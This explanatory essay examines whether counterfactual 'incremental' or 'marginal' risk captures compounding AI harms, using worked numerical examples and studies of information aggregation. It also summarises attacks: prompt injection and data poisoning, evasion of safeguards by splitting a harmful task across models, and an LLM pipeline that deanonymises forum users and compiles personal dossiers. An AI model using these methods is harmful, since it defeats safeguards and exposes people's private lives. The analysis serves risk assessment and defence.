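# Nonlinear and compounding risk from AI systems, and the counterfactual definition of incremental risk

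## What do incremental, linear and compounding risk mean?

Incremental risk is the difference in expected harm between the world with an AI system and the same world without it. Governments, AI companies and researchers use the idea when deciding whether to release, buy or restrict a system. Almost every harm that people fear from AI, such as fraud, hacking, medical error or leaked data, also happens without AI, so it makes sense to ask how much a given system adds. Critics think this question works for small, separate risks but not for risks that make one another worse. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about definitions.

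### Risk as a difference between two worlds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research that came out in February 2026 under the chairmanship of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply them. List everything that could go wrong, multiply the size of each harm by its probability, and add up the results. The sum is the expected harm, or E[harm]. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million, for example, is an expected harm of $10,000. Incremental risk is then:

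E[harm with the system] − E[harm without the system]

The world in the second term is the baseline.

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system to read scans (the numbers are invented). Its radiologists miss 40 tumours a year. With the system, they would miss 30 of those, plus 4 that they would have caught on their own. The total would fall from 40 to 34, so the incremental risk is −6 missed tumours a year. The system lowers the overall risk, even though the patients with the 4 newly missed tumours would have a grievance.

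Some writers use "incremental risk" for the 4 new misses. In CircleID's *Incremental AI Risk*, the regulatory specialist Sami Salih borrows the term from banking, where the Basel Committee's Incremental Risk Charge is a familiar rule, and asks which risks arise only because AI is present. Someone who stops at that question will list the new misses but may not subtract the old ones, and so could conclude that AI increased the risk when it reduced it.

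AI companies and most policy documents use the term "marginal risk" instead of "incremental risk". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the extent to which releasing a model "counterfactually increases risk", meaning relative to the risk that existing models and other technologies would have posed anyway. The term can mislead because economists use "marginal" for the effect of one more unit, and in ordinary speech it means slight. In AI policy, it refers to the whole difference in risk between having the system and not having it, however large.

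### How the idea entered AI policy

The term caught on in a debate about open models. In 2023 several governments were considering whether to let developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them. Researchers had shown that open models could write phishing emails and disinformation and could supply facts about dangerous pathogens. In a Stanford policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) objected that these demonstrations did not compare open models with closed models or with older technologies such as search engines. They argued that what mattered was how much open models raise the risk relative to those alternatives, and they found little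 evidence on that.

Two months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question into a procedure, which they adapted from the way computer-security specialists model threats. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
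3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given that background.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure on two cases and got opposite results. The first was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and patch vulnerabilities first. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded at it with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. They stated that this judgment assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and continue investing in them.

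Their other case was sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made these possible years before, and one Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000. But users can tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then run it on a phone or laptop. They found a considerable marginal risk and could foresee no good defence.

Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but that it cannot show on its own that open models have raised the risk. One of the seven found that open models give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was on the public internet. According to a summary from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, researchers talk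 past each other without an agreed method.

The framework has limits that matter for the later dispute. It covers only intentional misuse, so it excludes cases where an honest employee trusts a wrong answer. The paper discusses how many applications that depend on one model can fail together, but it does so under the benefits of openness, because users who customise open models might make such failures less uniform. The paper also acknowledges that the six steps cannot capture dangers nobody has thought of and offer no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

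Within months, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took up the approach in a report on open weights, which an executive order from President Biden had required. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency used a "marginal risk analysis", which looked at the risks specific to open weights rather than the general risks of AI. It concluded that the government should not restrict open weights.

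*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, later advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk. It used the term more broadly, for the risk of foundation models in general, open or closed, beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies. An assessor who found a low marginal risk in early 2024 would have had to reassess it a year later. By then, the report noted, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

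The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopts the idea in its chapter on open-weight models, with two warnings. Estimating how a release affects later harm is complex and depends on context. Small increases in risk over successive releases can also add up to a large total even if each looks acceptable, a pattern called risk creep.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about successive releases in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They base the amount of testing on how a release compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds those models calls for the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light measures. They add that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against a baseline, nearly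 three years after the Stanford group asked for this.

### Four shapes that risk can take

Incremental risk is a single number for a single comparison, so it does not show what would happen if use of the system doubled. That requires a curve that plots expected harm against the amount of use.

Risk is linear when each further use adds the same amount of risk. For example, someone who drives the same road twice as often has roughly twice the chance of a crash over the year. When risk is linear, a company can estimate the harm from 10,000 users by running a trial with 100 and multiplying the result by 100.

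Other risk curves bend upward. At a party in flu season, any guest can infect any other. Ten guests make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of guests more than quadruples the routes the virus can take. Scaling up in proportion from a small party would give far too low an estimate.

Sometimes the harm stays near zero and then jumps. For example, a kitchen circuit can run a kettle and a toaster safely, but adding a heater may push the load past the breaker's limit and cut power to everything on the circuit at once. Testing only loads below the limit does not show where the limit is.

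Risk can also level off. A burglar needs only one way in, so the first unlocked door matters much more than the fourth. Much of the Stanford argument about open models works the same way. If a would-be attacker can already read about a pathogen in an encyclopedia, one more source adds little risk.

Risk is nonlinear whenever it doesn't grow in a straight line. Compounding risk is a type of nonlinear risk in which one increase makes later ones larger, or several increases together add more than the sum of their separate effects. The party and the kitchen circuit are examples. The risk from unlocked doors is also nonlinear, but each additional unlocked door adds less risk than the one before. Showing that AI risk is nonlinear therefore doesn't show that anyone has underestimated it. Real cases also change pattern over time, as when flu spreads faster and faster through a crowd, then slows once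 most people have had it.

A small calculation separates compounding from plain addition. Suppose a glass of wine adds 1 unit of expected harm, a sleeping pill adds 1, and the two together add 10. Subtract the separate risks from the joint risk and 8 units remain:

interaction effect = (risk added by both) − (risk added by the first alone) − (risk added by the second alone)

An assessor who tests the wine and the pill on different evenings and adds the results will report 2. Adding is accurate if the interaction effect is zero, but it overstates the danger if the effect is negative, as with the doors.

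Expected harm can also mislead, because very different risks can have the same average. A certain loss of $10,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million have the same expected value, but a small firm might survive only the first. Tail risk means the probability and size of such rare, very large losses.

Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, describes a simulation of firms that adopt AI without managing the side effects. Their average errors fall by 38%, but their worst-case quarterly losses rise by 56%. The cause is correlated error, the tendency of several people or systems to be wrong on the same cases at the same time. Staff who defer to the same AI make the same mistakes, so those mistakes add up instead of cancelling out. These results are simulated, not measured in real firms, but they show that the average and the worst case can move in opposite directions.

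### The objection and the reply

Much of the dispute concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that can act on their own, for instance by sending emails, changing files or running code. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects agents to bring a steady run of accidents. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that failures in complex systems with tightly connected parts interact in ways designers cannot foresee, making some accidents inevitable regardless of safety devices. Agents act fast, and companies are installing them in systems that already fit Perrow's description.

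Agents also give attackers new openings. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an AI system reads, such as an email, document or web page, so that the system treats it as an instruction. Gradient Flow's *The biggest AI risks sit outside the model* points out that once the system has tools, the result can be an unauthorised action rather than just a bad answer. GARP, a professional association for risk managers, cites a flaw in Microsoft Copilot from mid-2025 that let attackers extract files from a company's cloud storage. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a system's training data or reference documents to change its behaviour. Google compares this to maliciously altering an application's logic, and notes that an attacker may only need to pollute a public source that a developer will later collect.

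Critics argue that assessing AI one use at a time misses most of the danger. Through information aggregation, harmless facts that different employees paste into a chatbot may together reveal something that no single fact did. A thousand analysts who consult the same model may all misjudge the same case, whereas analysts working alone would have disagreed and caught the mistake. A single poisoned document or injected instruction may reach every system that reads it, a scale no human con artist could match. On this view, the total risk exceeds the sum of the increments, so a policy that approves each increment separately will approve too much. Defenders of incremental risk reply that the definition compares two whole worlds rather than adding up single uses. In one world the system is in use across all the employees, files and agents, and in the other it is not used at all, so the difference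 already includes any harm that comes from combination, however harm grows with use.

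## Does measuring risk against a counterfactual answer the objection?

The defenders are right that the difference in harm between a world with an AI system and a world without it includes any compounding, however the harm grows. But critics also object that assessors rarely measure this difference, and the defenders' reply doesn't address that objection.

People who define marginal risk and people who warn that risks compound seldom address each other's ideas in print, so readers have to piece the argument together from the literature on marginal risk. Even Salih's CircleID post, which defines incremental risk and adds that AI "amplifies and compounds" existing risks, never discusses how the two ideas fit together.

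### The objection at full strength

Intelligence agencies are a good test case because they are adopting AI quickly and depend on one another's information. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects the agency's analytic platforms to include AI co-workers that help draft key judgments within a couple of years.

Suppose ten agencies each want to join one shared system of this kind. Each in turn runs a pilot, finds a little added error and judges it acceptable. All ten could be honest and careful and still get the total risk badly wrong. An AI error misleads one agency when only one uses the system, but it may mislead all ten at once when they all use it, and no single pilot would show that.

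Better engineering inside each agency might not help either. Jackson expects some AI damage to spread by contagion. In the two worst of his four scenarios for AI adoption, companies and countries repeatedly suffer from incidents that other people's AI caused. An agency that studied only its own use of AI would miss these incidents.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a precedent from finance. On 6 May 2010 the main US stock indices plunged, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value, and rebounded, all in less than half an hour. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order and to the high-frequency trading algorithms that sold after it. The move to automated trading, unlike the crash, had taken years. Presumably most firms that automated had compared their own trading before and after and were satisfied with the results.

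In the blog post *marginal risk is bs*, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger argues that judging each step by its marginal risk gives developers an incentive to take smaller steps. A developer whose next step looks too risky can divide it into smaller ones that will each pass, and still progress at the same pace. He also objects on moral grounds that if a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the discovery that another laboratory is just as careless doesn't make the first one acceptable.

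### Ten agencies and 100 units of harm

This version of the example uses invented numbers to show what the reply achieves. The AI makes one error a year for each agency that uses it, and each error causes one unit of harm to every agency on the system. Without the system, these errors would not occur, so the baseline is zero.

One agency suffers 1 unit of harm a year. With two agencies there are two errors, and each agency suffers from both, so the harm is 4 units. With *n* agencies the harm is *n* × *n*, so ten agencies suffer 100 units. The incremental risk of the whole programme is 100 − 0 = 100 units, which includes all of the compounding.

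Now let the agencies join one at a time. The first adds 1 unit. The second raises the total from 1 to 4, so it adds 3. The third adds 5, and the tenth, which raises the total from 81 to 100, adds 19. Together:

1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 11 + 13 + 15 + 17 + 19 = 100

Squares are not special here. Write R(*n*) for the expected harm with *n* agencies on the system, and the increments add up like this:

[R(1) − R(0)] + [R(2) − R(1)] + … + [R(10) − R(9)] = R(10) − R(0)

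Each middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This holds whether the curve bends upward, jumps, levels off, or rises and falls.

In the critic's story, the first agency's pilot measured that agency's increment correctly. The mistake was to assume that the tenth increment would look like the first. Multiplying the first increment by ten gives 10, a tenth of the true total. Extrapolation can also overstate the harm. If ten agencies would all leak the same file, and the first leak does all the damage, the increments are 1, 0, 0 and so on, and multiplying the first by ten overstates the harm tenfold.

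Who suffers the harm also matters. Of the 19 units that the tenth agency adds, it suffers 10 itself, because ten errors now reach it. The other 9 fall on the existing agencies, which each suffer from the newcomer's error. If every agency recorded only the harm to itself on joining, the ten records would add up to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, leaving 45 units unrecorded. Jackson's worry about contagion is partly about this unrecorded harm.

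Defenders of the counterfactual definition can also make the mistake of adding up increments that overlap. Once all ten agencies are on the system, each might ask how much harm would disappear if it alone left. Each would correctly answer 19, but the ten answers add up to 190, nearly twice the harm that exists. Increments add up to the total only when each one starts where the previous one stopped. In the case of the leaked file, each agency would answer zero because the other nine would leak it anyway, so the answers would add up to zero even though the harm is real.

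### When different things combine

The ten agencies were all alike. The wine and the sleeping pill were different things that made each other worse, and there the interaction effect came from the risk that each one added. If R instead stands for the total expected harm in a given world, background risk included, the interaction effect of two changes, A and B, is:

R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

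The last term adds back the background risk, which all four totals include. R(A and B) includes it once, but subtracting R(A) and R(B) removes it twice.

Cyberattacks show how such effects can arise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of attacks and breaks the risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with the AI available at the time than without it, and all four factors contributed to the increase. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but the breakdown is still useful because factors like these multiply, so increases in several of them compound.

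Take an invented case with two of them. Without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. That comes to $100,000. An AI that only doubled the number of attempts would raise the total to $200,000. An AI that only doubled the success rate would also raise it to $200,000. An AI that did both would bring 2,000 attempts with 2% succeeding, or 40 successes, at a cost of $400,000. The interaction effect is:

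$400,000 − $200,000 − $200,000 + $100,000 = $100,000

The AI's incremental risk is $300,000. Researchers who tested volume in one study and persuasiveness in another, then added the results, would get $200,000. Someone who could compare the whole world with and without the AI would get $300,000, even without knowing that volume and persuasiveness interact.

Policy needs to measure the combined effect of the two changes as a difference in harm, because victims lose dollars. On a scale of ratios, the changes don't interact, since each doubles the harm and together they quadruple it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that increases in risk should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

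The defenders are right about the counterfactual definition. Even Jackson, who argues at length from complex systems, judges whole worlds when he ranks his four futures by the total benefits of AI minus its total costs, including contagion.

### What the definition leaves open

The counterfactual definition specifies which risk to measure, but assessors still have to estimate its size. To get the figure of 19 for the tenth agency, they have to study a system that nine agencies already use, or have a good model of how errors spread between agencies. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers one method, in which assessors begin with bounded cases and work outward to interaction effects, but it acknowledges that they will often have to reason without direct evidence.

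Some risks have no historical baseline to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies and incident reports, and then estimates how much the models add. It notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI have no baseline of this kind. Strictly speaking, their baseline is zero, since a world without AI has no rogue AI. Subtracting zero is valid but doesn't help, because the increment is then the whole risk, which is the difficult thing to estimate.

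Even with perfect data, an assessor would have to choose what to remove from the imagined world. Removing one analyst's question to the shared system hardly changes the harm, removing the tenth agency reduces it by 19 units, and removing the whole programme reduces it by 100. All three are incremental risks, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one. Asking about "the model" doesn't avoid the choice either. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, points out that the risk isn't a fixed property of a model in isolation and may change with the data, the computing power and the conditions of use.

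Analyzing one kind of misuse at a time, as the six-step procedure from Kapoor and colleagues does, has advantages. They complain that researchers who discuss "cybersecurity risk" often lump together threats that need separate analysis. Writing malware and finding vulnerabilities, for example, call for different evidence. But an attacker may use one to help with the other, and separate analyses would miss that interaction.

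Large units also pose a problem, because someone has to decide where the system ends. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that standards give little guidance on where to draw the boundary of systems that combine parts from several vendors, and that this creates blind spots where the parts connect. One would also expect interaction effects there.

A sensible rule is to match the unit to the decision. A minister deciding whether to start the programme needs the figure of 100, and an official deciding whether to admit a tenth agency needs the figure of 19. The rule fails when no one decides about the programme as a whole. If ten agencies can each decide to join and no one can stop the programme, no one is responsible for considering the figure of 100.

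Much of Krueger's complaint is about the choice of counterfactual. As he describes marginal risk, a developer asks how much worse one more dangerous AI system would make things, given that others are already building them. Asking how much worse the whole industry makes things is equally counterfactual, but the answer is much larger and no single company can act on it. In the discussion under his post, Krueger says he objects to how institutions use the concept to justify unacceptable risks. That objection does not refute measuring risk against a counterfactual, though a government that only asks about one developer at a time would have good reason to worry.

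The period assessed matters as much as the unit. If one agency joins the shared system each year, an assessor who stops after the first year will count 1 unit of harm. Over ten years the total is 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 100 = 385. Tse and colleagues warn that a comparison on the day of release does not establish how much harm an open-weight model will eventually do. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. If users can still bypass such a model's safeguards with prompts, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards further. They want developers to name in advance the events that would trigger a new comparison. SC Media's *The deferral trap* stresses that attackers improve while an organisation waits, so the baseline can change too.

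A separate problem is that averages can hide tail risk. Suppose ordinary mistakes cost the ten agencies $100 million a year without the shared system. With it, those mistakes cost only $50 million, but each year brings a 1% chance of a shared failure that costs $5 billion. The expected annual loss with the system is $50 million plus 1% of $5 billion, or $100 million again. The incremental risk, measured as the difference in expected harm, is zero, although the tail risk is far larger.

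In practice the assessor may do worse than that. There is about a 90% chance that ten years of records would contain no shared failure, and the system would then appear to have halved losses.

But the assessor can compare measures other than averages. Banks and insurers also use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. In the worst 2.5% of years, the agencies would lose an average of $100 million without the system and about $2.05 billion with it, a difference of $1.95 billion. Finance also has a way to divide such a loss among its sources. *Static marginal expected shortfall* (2025) studies a measure of how much each institution contributes to the whole financial system's loss in its worst cases. So the counterfactual method can handle tail risk if the assessor compares tail losses and has some way to estimate them.

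### Is the reply true only by stipulation?

A critic could accept all of this arithmetic and still object that the defender seems to have won the argument by choosing a convenient definition. If incremental risk is defined to include every effect, no evidence could show that it leaves one out.

The claim that incremental risk includes compounding is true by definition, just as profit is revenue minus costs by definition. The profit formula gives no information about a particular company, but it is enough to refute the argument that the idea of profit can't apply to a firm whose costs are accelerating. Likewise, the definition of incremental risk is enough to show that "a comparison of two worlds is the wrong tool" doesn't follow from "AI risks compound."

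A claim that an actual system's incremental risk is low needs evidence about the whole unit over the whole period, which the definition does not provide. The comparison with profit is useful here too, because firms that mislead investors usually do so by leaving costs off the books, not by getting the subtraction wrong.

Defenders of the counterfactual definition go wrong when they confuse incremental risk as defined with their own estimate of it. Suppose an official runs the one-agency pilot, multiplies the result by ten and reports 10 units. A critic objects that the errors will compound, and the official answers that incremental risk already includes compounding. The critic is right, because although the definition includes compounding, the official's estimate leaves it out and is 90 units too low.

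Once both sides accept the counterfactual definition, "AI risk is nonlinear" is no longer an objection by itself. The critic also needs to name a mechanism, show that it operates, and show that the existing estimates omit it. The answer may differ from one risk to the next. *Dimensional Characterization* classes gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict as nonlinear, but cyberattacks, biological weapons and even a sudden AI takeover as linear. In that paper, nonlinearity mainly means complex systems with feedback loops, so a risk can be linear and still catastrophic. The classification also fits poorly with the multiplying factors in the cyberattack models, so it helps to ask people what they mean by "linear" before arguing about it.

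### Two meanings of "incremental"

Part of the disagreement is about the word "incremental", which, like "marginal", suggests something small in everyday use, as in "incremental progress". An assessor can easily start with the defined meaning ("we should assess the incremental risk"), slip into the everyday one ("the risk is only incremental") and approve a system without any measurement to support the decision. Incremental risk in the defined sense can be large, as with the shared system, where all 100 units of risk are incremental.

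In 2024, a reader of the Stanford framework objected that a company that had lost $25 million to a deepfake of its finance chief would hardly agree that the risk was low. The framework's developers replied that they had never meant the risk itself was marginal or low, only that one should measure it against closed models and older technology such as the internet. Their own finding on sexualised images supports this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise writes of "heightened marginal risk" when a model is more than an equally effective substitute for existing tools.

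Critics can also misread "incremental" as "in small steps." They will then think that a sudden jump in harm refutes the whole approach, even though a jump is a large increment.

Every option carries some risk, so zero risk is the wrong comparison. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, made a similar point when he said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. But we can't infer from this whether the added risk is small or large.

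The choice of baseline can make a model's incremental risk look large or small. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose the expected harm is 10 units in a world without AI, 40 with a company's previous model, 44 with a rival's latest model, and 45 once the company releases its new one. The new model's incremental risk is 35, 5 or 1, depending on the baseline. Each figure is correct for its baseline, but a company that publishes only the last reports a small increment even though expected harm is 35 units higher than in a world without AI.

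European transport regulation also compares risk with an existing standard, under a principle that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. With AI, researchers worry about a baseline that rises with each release. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls marginal risk a sensible approach in general, but finds that some companies' safety policies now let them weaken their protections if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had already warned that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

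*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same slippery-slope concern and rejects a baseline that includes every model already on the market, because some of those models lack adequate safeguards. It still recommends looking for "substantial" increases in marginal risk over standard tools such as internet search. It defines "substantial" as anything greater than detectable, so even a small increase can count.

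## When does combining harmless information create new risk?

Information aggregation is the easiest to check of the mechanisms that critics point to, because simple counting shows that it compounds. AI's contribution is harder to determine, since spies, journalists and advertisers were combining harmless facts long before language models existed.

### Why the last few facts matter most

Suppose someone is looking for one person among the 330 million or so in the United States, and learns yes-or-no facts that each fit half the people still on the list. "Born between January and June" is roughly such a fact. If the facts are independent, each one halves the list:

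| Facts known | People who still fit | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 322,000 | 0.0003% |
| 20 | 315 | 0.3% |
| 25 | 10 | 10% |
| 27 | 2.5 | 41% |
| 28 | 1.2 | 81% |

The figure is 28 because 2 to the 28th power is about 268 million, close to the population. If the harm lies in naming the person, the first 20 facts cause almost none of it, while the last three raise the chance of a correct guess from 10% to 81%. Those three would have looked trivial if they had come first, because a fact's effect depends on what is already known. So a reviewer who considers each fact as though nobody knew the other 27 will approve all of them.

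Real facts rarely cut the list of possible people exactly in half. Someone who knows that a woman is a hospital nurse learns little from hearing that she works shifts, because the two facts overlap. A fact that fits only one person in a thousand narrows the list much more, about as much as halving it ten times. Once an investigator has the person's name, further facts don't add to the risk of identification, although they may still embarrass her.

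Combining documents can reveal things other than a name. One document might give the date of a shipment and another its route, which together show when and where it will travel. Ten documents make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If one pair in a thousand reveals something that neither document does alone, ten documents will probably contain no such pair, and a hundred will contain about five. A person comparing 4,950 pairs at five minutes each would need more than 400 hours, and nobody has thought that worth doing for most people's papers.

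### Mosaics before AI

American officials call this idea the mosaic theory. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) describes it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering: items of little or no use to whoever holds them can become significant when combined. According to the legal forum Just Security, the government has mostly used the theory to classify documents and to refuse public requests for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act.

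Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that itself meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. This second condition is similar to an interaction effect because it considers only what the combination adds beyond the separate items. The previous order had the same rule, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the Navy told its classifiers to give compilations more attention under that order.

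*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on classification practice, acknowledges that the opposite rule might seem obvious: if every item is unclassified, the compilation is too. Another option is to classify only the item that reveals the secret. This works when one fact narrows the possibilities much more than the others do, but it fails in the example of the 28 facts because no item is more revealing than the rest.

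Courts have applied the same reasoning to the police. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court used the government's own mosaic argument in judging long-term tracking of a suspect's movements. As emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* recounts, the court quoted an earlier case about CIA secrecy, which held that apparently trivial facts may matter greatly to someone with "a broad view of the scene". Anyone on the street can see a man drive to a clinic, but a month of his journeys taken together may show an illness, a religion or an affair.

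Computer scientists have measured how few facts it takes to single someone out. The best-known result is Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postal code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) still cites that figure, but Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%. By either figure, three facts that are each shared by many people can together identify most Americans. The country has more than 30,000 postal codes, and people under 80 have about 29,000 possible birth dates, so with two genders there are some 1.7 billion combinations, several for every resident.

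One team found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. To identify someone from a unique combination like this, an attacker also needs a second source that attaches a name to it. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used public IMDb profiles this way after Netflix published anonymous film ratings, and linked some of the raters to their profiles using a handful of films each.

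### What language models change

These older attacks needed structured data, such as ratings or coordinates. Most of what people disclose online is prose, and linking it used to require a patient human reader, but language models can now read it. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models inferred people's locations, occupations and incomes from forum posts. One such system, AutoProfiler, extracted personal attributes with 85–92% accuracy.

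Identifying a person from their attributes is harder. Lermen and colleagues began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, so the right answers were known. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, summarised each person's posts and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly. It declined to guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

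A larger experiment ran in the other direction, from 987 known LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 forum accounts. The attack had four stages:

1. A model turns each person's posts into a short biography.
2. A numerical measure of similarity finds the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A model picks the best match from the shortlist, and a stronger model checks it.
4. The program drops the matches in which the checking model has little confidence.

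With the cut-off set so that 99% of the guesses were right, the method found 45% of the people. An adaptation of the Netflix attack found 0.1% and similarity search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model reason about the shortlist.

Their test on film fans is the most useful one here because it measures part of how risk grows as more information is combined. They split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users into posts in the main film forum and posts in smaller film forums, then tried to match the two halves using only opinions about films. When 90% of guesses had to be right, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Ten times 3.1% is only 31%, so the risk seems to compound, growing faster than the number of shared films. The comparison is loose, however, because "ten or more" includes people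 who mentioned far more than ten.

All these success rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't hiding, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. The team also tested the agent on a more realistic case, using interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published in redacted form. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, and the team judged 9 of those names correct but could not fully verify them.

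In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) went from naming people to investigating them. Their agent wrote dossiers on consenting volunteers from sources that anyone can query. It worked out one man's home address from his family's email domain, which contained the street's initials and the house number. Another dossier gave the dates of two relationships. None of the dates was secret by itself, but the volunteer confirmed that the overlap revealed an affair that had seemed well hidden.

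The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), describes a test in which three professional investigators and an AI agent each tried to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers. After about four hours, the investigators, who could also use AI, had scored 55% at an average cost of $284. The agent matched that score for $16 and, when it continued, reached 78% for $70. However, the test had only seven subjects and did not allow investigators to knock on doors or make phone calls, as they normally can.

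Of the 89 volunteers who read their dossiers in full, 97% found at least one mistake. The agent concluded that a family cat with a Facebook account was a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, an error the volunteer said could end a career. Combining information can therefore harm people through false conclusions as well as true ones, and people are less likely to check a cheap dossier carefully.

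The same can be done with phone data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026), 465 people ran an app that passed their photos, calendars, contacts and location to a language model, which guessed at things such as their health and politics. The guesses were often right and sometimes wrong. Some were about friends and relatives who had never installed the app.

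Removing identifying details still works in some settings. Maier (2026) reports in *The Text Beside the Image* that replacing the identifying details in clinical notes has become very safe if a hospital runs enough different detectors over the text. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify the people in anonymised court decisions. My guess is that this is because a radiology report contains less about a person's life than ten years of forum comments do.

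### Models that are safe apart

Combining the capabilities of different models can also create new risk. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observe that many harmful tasks consist of a hard part that looks innocent and an easy part that doesn't. A strong model will do the hard part but refuse the easy one, while a weak model with few safeguards will attempt both but can only do the easy one. An attacker can therefore complete the task by giving each model the part it will do well.

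On one task, writing code with a deliberate security flaw, the best-known pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone, so nearly all of that risk came from combining them. Other pairs gained much less. For example, one weak model succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% of the time with the same strong model. AI models wrote the test questions and graded the answers, and all the models are now old, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

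Jones and colleagues concluded that testing models one at a time misses some of the risk, and that even a perfectly behaved model could have a large marginal risk. Both points fit the counterfactual definition. Releasing the strong model adds about 40 percentage points if the weak model is already available, and nothing if it isn't. A laboratory that tests the strong model alone therefore measures no increase, although its customers can use both models.

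Later work has applied the idea to personal data, though this is not quite a replication. Li got past a model's safeguards on interviews with scientists that Lermen and colleagues later used, by breaking the job into harmless-looking tasks. Lermen and colleagues did not need to split the job deliberately, because their method already consisted of summarising, searching and ranking. They doubt that AI companies can tell such requests from ordinary use.

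### Cheaper snooping or a new danger?

Without AI agents, the risk is already well above zero. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that data brokers sell detailed consumer profiles, face-search services index photographs from across the web, and skilled investigators can identify people from scattered clues. People could therefore find some of the same information without an AI agent, but it would cost more.

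The clearest change is in price. Volunteers estimated that their dossiers represented a median of 30 hours of human work. According to 爱范儿, that work would cost about $2,200 at investigators' rates, compared with roughly $100 for the agent. With $1 million, a government could buy about 450 dossiers from investigators or produce 10,000 with the agent.

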